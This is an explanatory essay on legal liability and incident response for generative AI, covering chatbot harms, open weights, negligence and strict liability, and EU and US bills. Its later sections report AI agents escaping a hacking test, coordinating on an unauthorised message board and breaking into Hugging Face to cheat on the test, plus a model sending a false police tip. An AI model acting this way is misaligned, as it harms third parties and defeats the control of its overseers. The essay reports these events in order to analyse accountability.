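The wrong dose is the easiest case. The developer knows that people ask chatbots about medicines. The mother can't judge the answer herself, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that people may defer to a system that feels like a collaborator. If users asked a million questions about doses a month and spent three minutes checking each answer, the checking would take 50,000 hours. A team of ten could spend a month, or about 1,600 hours, testing the chatbot on such questions and making it refer people to the label or a pharmacist. That would be worthwhile even if it made only one check in twenty unnecessary, because it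 would save users 2,500 hours a month. A clear warning beside the dose would count in the developer's favour, but a clause in the terms of service would not, since hardly anyone looking after a sick child would read it. If a pharmacy had put the chatbot on its own website, it would share the responsibility, because it chose how the chatbot would be used and employs people who could have tested the answers.

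When a man uses a generative AI product to make an abusive picture of a colleague, he could most easily prevent the harm by not making it, but it is pointless to rely on someone determined to do harm. The colleague can't protect herself because she doesn't know what he is doing, so the developer is the only party both able and possibly willing to prevent it. Holding the developer responsible doesn't reduce the man's guilt, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them. How much the developer answers for should depend on how hard the man had to work to make the picture. The developer is deeply implicated if he only had to press a button marked "remove clothes", but has much less to answer for if he spent a week defeating filters that had stopped everyone else.

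The travel agency chose the permissions and knows its own bookings, and five minutes in the settings would have prevented the loss. The agency is therefore primarily responsible, provided the product gave it a real choice. If the set-up screen offered only full access or none, that responsibility shifts to the product developer, who made the decision. The lab that trained the model could do nothing about one agency's settings, but it is responsible for training a model that deletes records when it is unsure instead of asking.

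Profit is the weakest of the four reasons on its own. Everyone in the chain profits, including the travel agency, and a charity that gives its chatbot away should still test it. But profit helps decide who should pay, since a company with a million customers can spread the cost of an accident among them. Control and foresight help decide who is to blame, and the ability to prevent harm cheaply helps decide who should act beforehand. Cooper and colleagues use that ability to argue for strict liability, which would make the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even without proof of carelessness. One party can therefore be to blame for a harm while another has a duty to prevent it or pay for it.

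### When the developer publishes the weights

In all three cases the developer could repair its product the next day, but a developer can't stop, monitor or recall copies of a model whose weights it has published. If the man had downloaded an open-weight image generator and removed its filter, the developer could not have refused his request.

The four reasons lead to different answers for open weights. The developer could control the design and prevent misuse only before release. It could foresee that somebody would remove the safeguards, though not who or when. The developer may earn nothing from the model, or it may be a large company that gives the model away to attract customers to its other products. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a developer releases a system when they decide who must deal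 with its harms. For open weights, that means judging the developer mainly on what it did before release.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can reduce the risk of misuse beforehand. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, because a model that never learned something is harder to misuse than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse. Its testers can attack the model as a hostile user would, by retraining it on harmful examples. Publishing the weights in effect publishes that retrained model too. The developer can also offer the model through its own servers for six months and see how people abuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. It can publish a weaker version, or supply filters and a guide to the model's limits for companies that build on it. A licence that forbids abuse is useful against a company that can be identified, but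 not against an anonymous user.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer can still publish a corrected version, warn people about a flaw and ask hosting sites to take the old version down. These steps don't change or delete copies that people have already downloaded.

EU law places lighter duties on providers of open models. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on the model. A provider is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, along with details of the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with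 more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not the weights are open. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that bars commercial use doesn't count as open source.

Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24. A software firm that uses 10^21 operations to adapt the model to banking is at a thousandth of the threshold and takes on none of the model provider's duties, though it may have others as the provider of a system. A firm that exceeds the threshold is responsible only for its own changes.

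This protects small firms, but it measures the size of a change, not its danger. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so whoever does it will almost never count as a provider of the model. Meanwhile, the original developer can say with some truth that the altered model isn't the one it released.

Supporters of lighter duties for open models have several good arguments. Outside researchers can examine an open model without asking the lab for permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep its patients' records on site. Cobbe and colleagues warn that the supply chain is consolidating around a few large companies, and open models give customers some alternative, although running a big model often means renting those companies' servers. Volunteer projects have no compliance department, so heavy duties might end them without making anyone safer.

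The main argument against lighter duties for open developers is that release is irreversible. A company that hosts its model can fix a danger it missed in testing, but a company that publishes the weights has to find the danger before release. It makes sense to excuse open developers from duties that need continuing control, such as monitoring users or recalling a faulty version, because they cannot perform them. But because they cannot undo a release, they should have to meet stricter testing requirements beforehand, at least for models capable of serious harm. The EU's exception for systemic risk partly does this.

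Waiving documentation requirements for open models is odd. People who build on an open model can't tell from its weights what data it was trained on or which tests it failed, and most of them have no contact with the developer, so they can't ask.

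## When must a developer pay for harm?

The mother whose child took too much medicine on a chatbot's advice has a good moral claim against the developer. She will probably have to sue to get any money, and what she must prove depends on the rule the court applies.

Most American claims for accidental harm rest on negligence (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). The mother would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the overdose. She might show, for example, that nobody at the company tested the chatbot on children's doses. If the company tested it thoroughly and still missed the error, it would owe her nothing.

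In a product liability claim she would try to show that the chatbot was defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, such as a chatbot that refers every question about doses to the label. That is close to asking whether the developer was careful, so the two kinds of claim overlap in practice. It is also unclear whether software is a product at all. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, product liability grew up around physical goods and has given inconsistent results for software. (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.)

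Under strict liability she would need to prove only that the chatbot's answer caused the overdose. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares this to the rule for keeping a tiger, under which the owner must pay for any harm the tiger does, whatever precautions the owner took. Lawyers also call product liability "strict", because the victim must prove a defect but not carelessness. In arguments about AI, "strict liability" usually means the tiger rule, under which the victim doesn't have to prove either.

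### A safeguard that costs $5 million

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, say by shutting down the computers of a chain of hospitals. A safeguard costing $5 million would cut the chance to 0.2%. The expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $10 million without the safeguard and $2 million with it. The safeguard prevents $8 million of expected harm for $5 million, so a court that knew these figures would call it negligent to leave the safeguard out. American lawyers call this comparison the Hand formula, after the judge Learned Hand.

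| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $5 million |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $2 million |
| Developer's total expected cost under negligence | $10 million | $5 million |
| Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | $10 million | $7 million |
| Expected harm left with victims under negligence | $0 | $2 million |
| Expected harm left with victims under strict liability | $0 | $0 |

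Either rule gives the developer a reason to buy the safeguard. The hospitals and their patients bear the remaining $2 million under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

Whether the developer must pay for the $2 million of remaining harm can determine whether it releases the agent. If the agent would earn $6 million before the costs of the safeguard and that harm, the developer makes $1 million under negligence and loses $1 million under strict liability. If the agent has no other benefit, it is better not to release it, because those costs total $7 million. But if customers would gain another $20 million beyond what they pay, strict liability keeps a useful product off the market.

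In the table, victims always win against a careless developer. If they could prove carelessness only half the time, leaving out the safeguard would cost the developer an expected $5 million, exactly what the safeguard costs, and it would have no financial reason to buy it. Strict liability removes this problem because victims don't have to prove carelessness. It also rewards a developer for finding new safeguards. If $500,000 of research would halve the remaining risk, a developer that pays for all harm saves $1 million by doing it. Under negligence the developer saves nothing, since a victim is unlikely to prove it careless for not using a technique that nobody had discovered.

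Now suppose the firm has only $100 million. It can't pay more than that, so leaving out the safeguard costs it an expected $1 million at most. The safeguard would save it that $1 million under negligence, or $800,000 under strict liability, and both are less than the safeguard's $5 million cost. In this example, a firm needs assets of $500 million before the safeguard is worth buying under negligence, and $625 million under strict liability. The second figure is higher because a strictly liable firm still has to pay if the safeguard fails. For a firm with assets between $500 million and $625 million, a switch from negligence to strict liability would remove the incentive to buy the safeguard.

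### What counts as reasonable care

Courts rarely know the chance of an accident precisely, so they look at what similar companies do and what published standards recommend. This can give a voluntary standard some legal force.

Common practice is only a starting point for judging whether a developer took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites Learned Hand's 1932 decision about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. An AI lab that skips an inexpensive test therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors skip it.

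Kierans and colleagues argue that NIST's risk framework could already carry legal weight. A lab is free to ignore NIST's suggestion that it have a plan for halting a dangerous system. But if the lab's AI agent shuts down a hospital and nobody knows how to stop the agent, the hospital's lawyers can show the court the suggestion and ask why the lab had no plan.

Kierans and colleagues go further and say a company without such a plan would be liable for any resulting damage. This seems too confident. NIST tells companies to apply the framework as suits their needs and doesn't rank the many actions it suggests, so a court would still have to decide which ones a reasonable lab would take. The hospital would also have to show that a plan would have helped. A plan that began with a risk committee meeting would have made no difference if the agent did all its damage in four minutes.

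Following a standard can also protect a company from liability. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state proposals with "safe harbors" for companies that follow practices like NIST's. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this approach the carrot, since a company gets immunity from lawsuits in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The stick is ordinary liability, and the net is a fund that compensates victims quickly, regardless of who was at fault.

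Immunity for following a standard is worth offering only if the standard is demanding. A bank could follow Canada's voluntary code while leaving a faulty loan assistant running, and immunity would then leave its customers worse off than if there were no code. Standards also change. NIST is revising its framework on the White House's instructions, so the care a court expects of a lab could depend partly on which administration is in office.

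### What courts have decided so far

In the simplest case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could pay full price and claim a bereavement discount later, but the airline refused him the discount. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ruled that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Air Canada deployed the chatbot, so the case didn't settle what a chatbot's developer would owe. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

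In June 2026 a German court found Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words, "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Makers of coding tools make much the same argument as Google when their terms require users to check the output. But those users have at least accepted a contract, while a person falsely accused of a crime in a search summary may never have used Google.

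Schneier supports the ruling but thinks it could be devastating for Google's search summaries if it stands. Tests in early 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of summaries, and from five trillion searches a year Schneier estimates 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it counts a summary for every search, and most mistakes harm nobody. But Google could face many claims even if only one wrong summary in a million damaged someone's reputation.

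Cases about physical harm have gone less far. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. This was significant because the company had to answer a claim about a chatbot's design much as the maker of a physical product would. But the parties settled before a jury could decide whether the product was defective. By mid-October 2026 the company had filed for bankruptcy, according to Kahn. Anyone who still has a claim against it will probably have to share whatever is left with its other creditors.

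In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself make similar allegations about ChatGPT. A year later, OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). If OpenAI settles these cases too, the families may get compensation, but other developers will learn little about what the law requires of them.

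On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face by the company's agents that summer. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that it filed in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, or causing others to access them, without authorisation. It is not asking for compensation. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST argues that OpenAI switched off the agents' safeguards against hacking and gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

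LASST was not hacked. It sued under California's unfair competition law, arguing that responding to the incident took up staff time and money. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property, so the court may have to decide whether the staff time and spending count as such a loss before it considers what OpenAI did. LASST also has to connect the hack to people, and it alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", meaning that they avoided finding out.

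### The excuse that the AI acted alone

Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would now fail in California under AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Humanoid Liability, a website about injuries from AI and robots, explains that the law covers AI labs, software firms, banks and even individual users.

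AB 316 doesn't create strict liability, so a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Suppose a family misses its holiday because a travel agency's AI email agent deleted the booking. The agency can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, or that the software firm offered no narrower permissions than full access.

AB 316 stops a company from using what Matthias calls a responsibility gap as a defence, but it doesn't guarantee that somebody will pay for the harm. The maker of the self-adjusting lift in his example could no longer argue in a Californian court that the lift acted autonomously when it left an executive stranded. The maker could still argue that nobody could have foreseen this, and it might win a negligence case on that ground.

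### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into their own law. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Three of its changes matter most for generative AI.

European law treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or on the developer's servers. American courts are still deciding case by case whether software is a product.

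Courts can also order a developer to disclose evidence. If the mother in the medicine example presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, she could ask for the developer's tests on questions about doses. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets.

The court will presume that a product was defective if the developer refuses to hand over the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

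These rules would help the mother a good deal, but the developer could still argue that a wrong dose is information, not a defect in the product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed dangerously wrong health advice. The mother could answer that a newspaper prints what someone wrote, whereas the chatbot's software produced the dose, so the fault lies in how the product works. Her argument seems stronger, but courts haven't yet decided the point under the new directive.

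Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for a purely financial loss. The bank's customers therefore can't use it to recover the loan fee. The travel agency can't use it either, because it is a company and the data it lost were business records. Both would have to rely on contracts or on ordinary negligence law.

### The directive the EU withdrew

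A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with such claims by making it easier to prove fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose how the system worked and how people had used it. If the provider refused, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached its duty of care, unless it could show otherwise. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool could have used these rules even without a physical injury.

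The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Without the proposal, Kierans and colleagues find it unclear whether claimants will be able to see this documentation. The AI Act lets regulators demand it, but claimants can't get it just by asking the regulator.

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody would hesitate to blame the manufacturer. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, is already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

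Kokalari is right that Europe has many rules for AI, but a regulator's fine doesn't compensate the person harmed, so the AI Act is a poor reason to do without a liability law. In an interview in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Axel Voss, from Kokalari's own centre-right group, among the members concerned that people and businesses lack protection when large companies' experiments go wrong.

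The clearest gap in liability law is harm caused during experiments. The Product Liability Directive applies to products that have reached the market, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test and hacks a third party. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover testing and development. More experience with the directive won't extend it to products that haven't reached the market, though its supporters can reasonably ask to see how it works before a new act is passed.

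### The American bills

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is adequate for this. One of them, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, fears that an AI agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for without anyone being held responsible.

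Hacking is the main example. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI told them to. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not look to the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know. Kajunju's argument will get stronger with each incident, but a developer that knows agents sometimes hack may still not know that a particular agent is about to.

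Members of Congress and campaigners have proposed several ways to fill the gap:

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the other side would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it | A defective design, a missing warning or a broken warranty, among other grounds | Introduced in September 2025 |
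| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Missing safeguards by the developer, or a knowing risk by the operator | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm by the developer's agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (Future of Life Institute) | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm by the model | Model bill for states, July 2026 |

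The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. A court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes, so a victim wouldn't always have to find the fault inside the model. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a design could also count as defective if it was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't expressly define. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

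In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated a draft with similar rules. Mondaq reports that contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. A $100 cap on liability for a freelance programmer's $50,000 loss would be hard to defend under that rule. A developer and a deployer who both contributed to a harm would also be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. If the software firm that deployed a faulty assistant had no money left, its victims could collect from the lab.

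Hawley's newer bill, with Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law. According to the fullest account of it, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill has separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal and civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could prosecute.

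For a leading lab, the second half of the developer's test would hardly matter, because it is now widely known that such models can hack. A case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The bill is therefore close to a negligence rule with criminal penalties, and executives could go to prison under it, as Murphy has said. The threat of prison would matter to executives who can ignore a fine because their company would pay it.

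Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, is stricter towards developers. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties most need such a law because they can't protect themselves in the ways a customer can. The travel agency can read and negotiate a contract, or choose another product, but the family that booked a holiday has no say in which AI agent the agency uses.

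After OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This was a shift, since Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported in April 2026 that the company was backing limits on liability in a state bill. A framework limited to cyberattacks would not help a family harmed by a chatbot's conversation or a customer who paid the wrong fee.

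### Should careful developers pay?

Strict liability has gained support because AI labs say their safeguards are imperfect. American courts already apply it to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains however careful everyone is. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, argues that advanced AI fits this description, since no lab can fully remove the risk that its models will damage other people's computers. Under strict liability, judges and juries also wouldn't have to work through the latest research to decide what a reasonable lab would have done.

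Weil has likewise argued that courts should treat some work on advanced AI as "abnormally dangerous", which is another name for the same category. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported.

Courts might not take this step without a statute. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, whereas most hacks cause financial loss or expose data. Courts also tend to exclude activities that are in common use, and many people now use AI every day. But hardly anyone trains a frontier model or tests its hacking skills, so a court could treat that work as dangerous without treating a student's use of a chatbot the same way.

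Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence liability to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. His prediction may well be right, but social usefulness is not a strong reason to reject strict liability. Tunnels are useful too, and a company that blasts one must pay for the windows it breaks even if it was careful.

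Negligence law can also make fault easier to prove without imposing strict liability. Anat Lior of Drexel University gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from the violation without examining the car's software. The same reasoning would fit an AI agent that deletes a customer's database after she told it to stop. It would fit a subtle error in medical advice less well, because products from careful developers make such errors too.

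Opponents also worry about innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy, and several Republican senators at the 2026 hearing stressed competition with China. Developers can't charge for all the benefits they create, so making them pay for every harm will keep some good products off the market. But a negligence rule subsidises those products at the expense of the people they hurt. If the public gains from a product, it could pay for the product's accidents through a compensation fund (Haykel's net).

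The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) proposes a narrower rule. It would impose strict liability only for catastrophes, on the grounds that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure losses that large. The thresholds are 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or $1 billion of property damage. Only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to pay, which is ten times the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill would therefore not make a start-up liable for harm caused by its travel app, and the app's customers would gain no protection.

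Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open models. A lab can't fix or reprice copies that people have already downloaded, so it might publish nothing if it had to pay for everything people did with those copies. The EU's new directive avoids part of the problem by excluding free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

If only the operator had to pay, a lab could escape liability for its riskiest model by publishing the weights and letting others run it, many of whom couldn't pay for the harm. LawAI, a think tank, points out that existing law may treat someone else's deliberate misuse as breaking the causal link between the developer and the harm, which would leave victims to sue small, hostile groups with little money.

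A compromise in nuclear law might suit open models. As Kierans and colleagues explain, a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if it failed to take adequate security measures. Under a similar rule, a developer would pay for misuse of its published weights only if it had tested them poorly or ignored an obvious danger before release. This is a negligence rule, and it would leave some harm uncompensated to keep open models available.

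Kahn also warns that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. If a lab had to pay for every mistake a travel agency made with the lab's agent, it might prefer to run the travel agency itself, where it could control the agent's permissions. Dividing liability by how much each company contributed to the harm would reduce that incentive. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill (2026), a developer, a distributor and a deployer could each be liable to the victim for the whole loss, but would divide it among themselves in this way.

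Insolvency is the objection with the least satisfactory answer. The firm with $100 million and a $1 billion risk won't buy the $5 million safeguard under either rule. The obvious remedy is to require insurance for the whole $1 billion. If the insurer could check whether the safeguard was in place, installing it would cut a fair premium from about $10 million to $2 million, more than covering its price. But insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes, and may refuse to cover them or charge far more than the risk justifies.

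The United States dealt with a similar difficulty in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI companies a cap in return for certified safety practices. Victims would be paid quickly up to the cap, but someone other than the company would have to bear the cost of any damage above it.

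Weil has proposed awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that came close to something much worse. Suppose the flaw that could cause the $1 billion harm also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident, and the safeguard would cut this to 4%. The firm can't pay $900 million of the large loss, which leaves $9 million of expected harm that it has no reason to prevent. Extra damages of $45 million for the minor accident would add the missing $9 million to the firm's expected damages (20% of $45 million). Counting both risks, the safeguard would reduce the firm's expected damages by $8 million, the same amount as for a firm that could pay in full.

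This is ingenious, but a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen and then charge $45 million for an accident that may have cost very little. American constitutional law limits how far such damages can exceed the actual loss, so a court might refuse. If no firm could pay for the disaster and no insurer would cover it, a legislature that wants the $5 million safeguard may have to require it directly.

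## What must a developer do when its system causes harm?

When an AI system causes harm, somebody has to stop it, tell the people it has harmed and find out what went wrong. This can't wait for a court to decide whether the developer owes anyone money, which may take years. The work has seven steps, and much of it is still voluntary for AI developers.

| Step | What a rule requires | What is only good practice |
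|---|---|---|
| Detect | The EU AI Act makes providers of the most powerful models keep track of serious incidents. California makes large developers follow their own published plans for identifying them. | Watching models in testing as closely as models in products |
| Contain | China makes providers stop illegal output. From December 2027 the AI Act will make providers of high-risk systems correct, disable or withdraw one that breaks its rules. | Letting on-call staff stop a test, and setting a time limit for doing so |
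| Notify those affected | Data protection law, mainly for whoever held the data | Telling anyone else the system has harmed |
| Report to authorities | The AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act, for grave incidents | Reporting lesser incidents and near misses |
| Repair or compensate | Liability law, usually after a claim | Offering a remedy before anyone sues |
| Correct the cause | The AI Act makes providers of the most powerful models reduce systemic risks. | Fixing causes of smaller harms |
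| Publish what was learned | California makes large developers publish any material change to their safety frameworks. | A public account of the incident itself |

OpenAI had to work through most of these steps in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was measuring how well two of its models could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards to get a true reading. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. They got out and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not meant to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

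According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models its users download. There were smaller victims too, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026), but nobody was physically hurt.

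### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its staff shut the agents out, called in law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July an alert at OpenAI picked up agents misusing credentials inside the company's network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI concluded from this match and other traces in Hugging Face's records that its own agents were probably responsible.

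In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the alert on 19 July. But the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before that alert, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to recognise it.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances, which it described in August in its technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

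| Date | What staff at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the people who led the response in July |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
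| 5 July | Agents in control of an internal software server | Staff took the server offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Agents misusing credentials | Staff began stopping the tests |

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if it had, the page might not have helped, since the alert on 27 June didn't lead anyone to stop the test.

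A more useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. Staff now need a reason to continue, rather than a reason to stop as they did during the test in June. No law required OpenAI to adopt this rule, and it would work just as well for a bank with a faulty loan assistant.

### Stopping every copy

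OpenAI controlled the servers its agents ran on, so containment should have been fairly easy. The company stopped the hacking tests on 19 and 20 July and blocked them from running again. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. The company therefore took ten days from the alert to shut down the last version.

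The accountant at the furniture maker had one agent and one stop button. A lab may have thousands of agents, started by different teams and running on several versions of a model, so it needs a list of the running agents before it can stop them all. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests across the company.

In its own response to the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The leading commercial models refused, because a request full of attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a victim. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI has since given the company access to a programme for trusted cyber defenders. Labs could arrange such access in advance for likely targets, since a victim has little time to apply during an attack.

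### Telling the people affected

Data breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it must normally tell its regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, and must tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. The rule assumes that the intruder is a criminal who won't report the breach. When the intruder is a lab's own AI agent, the lab may know more than the victim does, yet neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a specific deadline for telling the victim.

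OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. On 28 July it added that agents had used other people's accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

Anthropic was slower to disclose some lesser incidents. On 9 October 2026 it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July one of its models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). In another incident, a model submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman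 said in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

Anthropic called the impact minimal, and it was minimal compared with the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a strong response to small harms. But the delay matters even though the harm was small, because Anthropic was the only party that could easily have found out that the tip was false. Hugging Face had alarms that could detect an intruder, but a detective who reads a plausible false tip gets no similar warning. If this tip had named a suspect, the police might have spent weeks investigating an innocent person.

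The bank's customers are in a similar position when they don't notice a wrong loan fee. A developer or deployer should be quickest to notify the people least able to discover the harm themselves.

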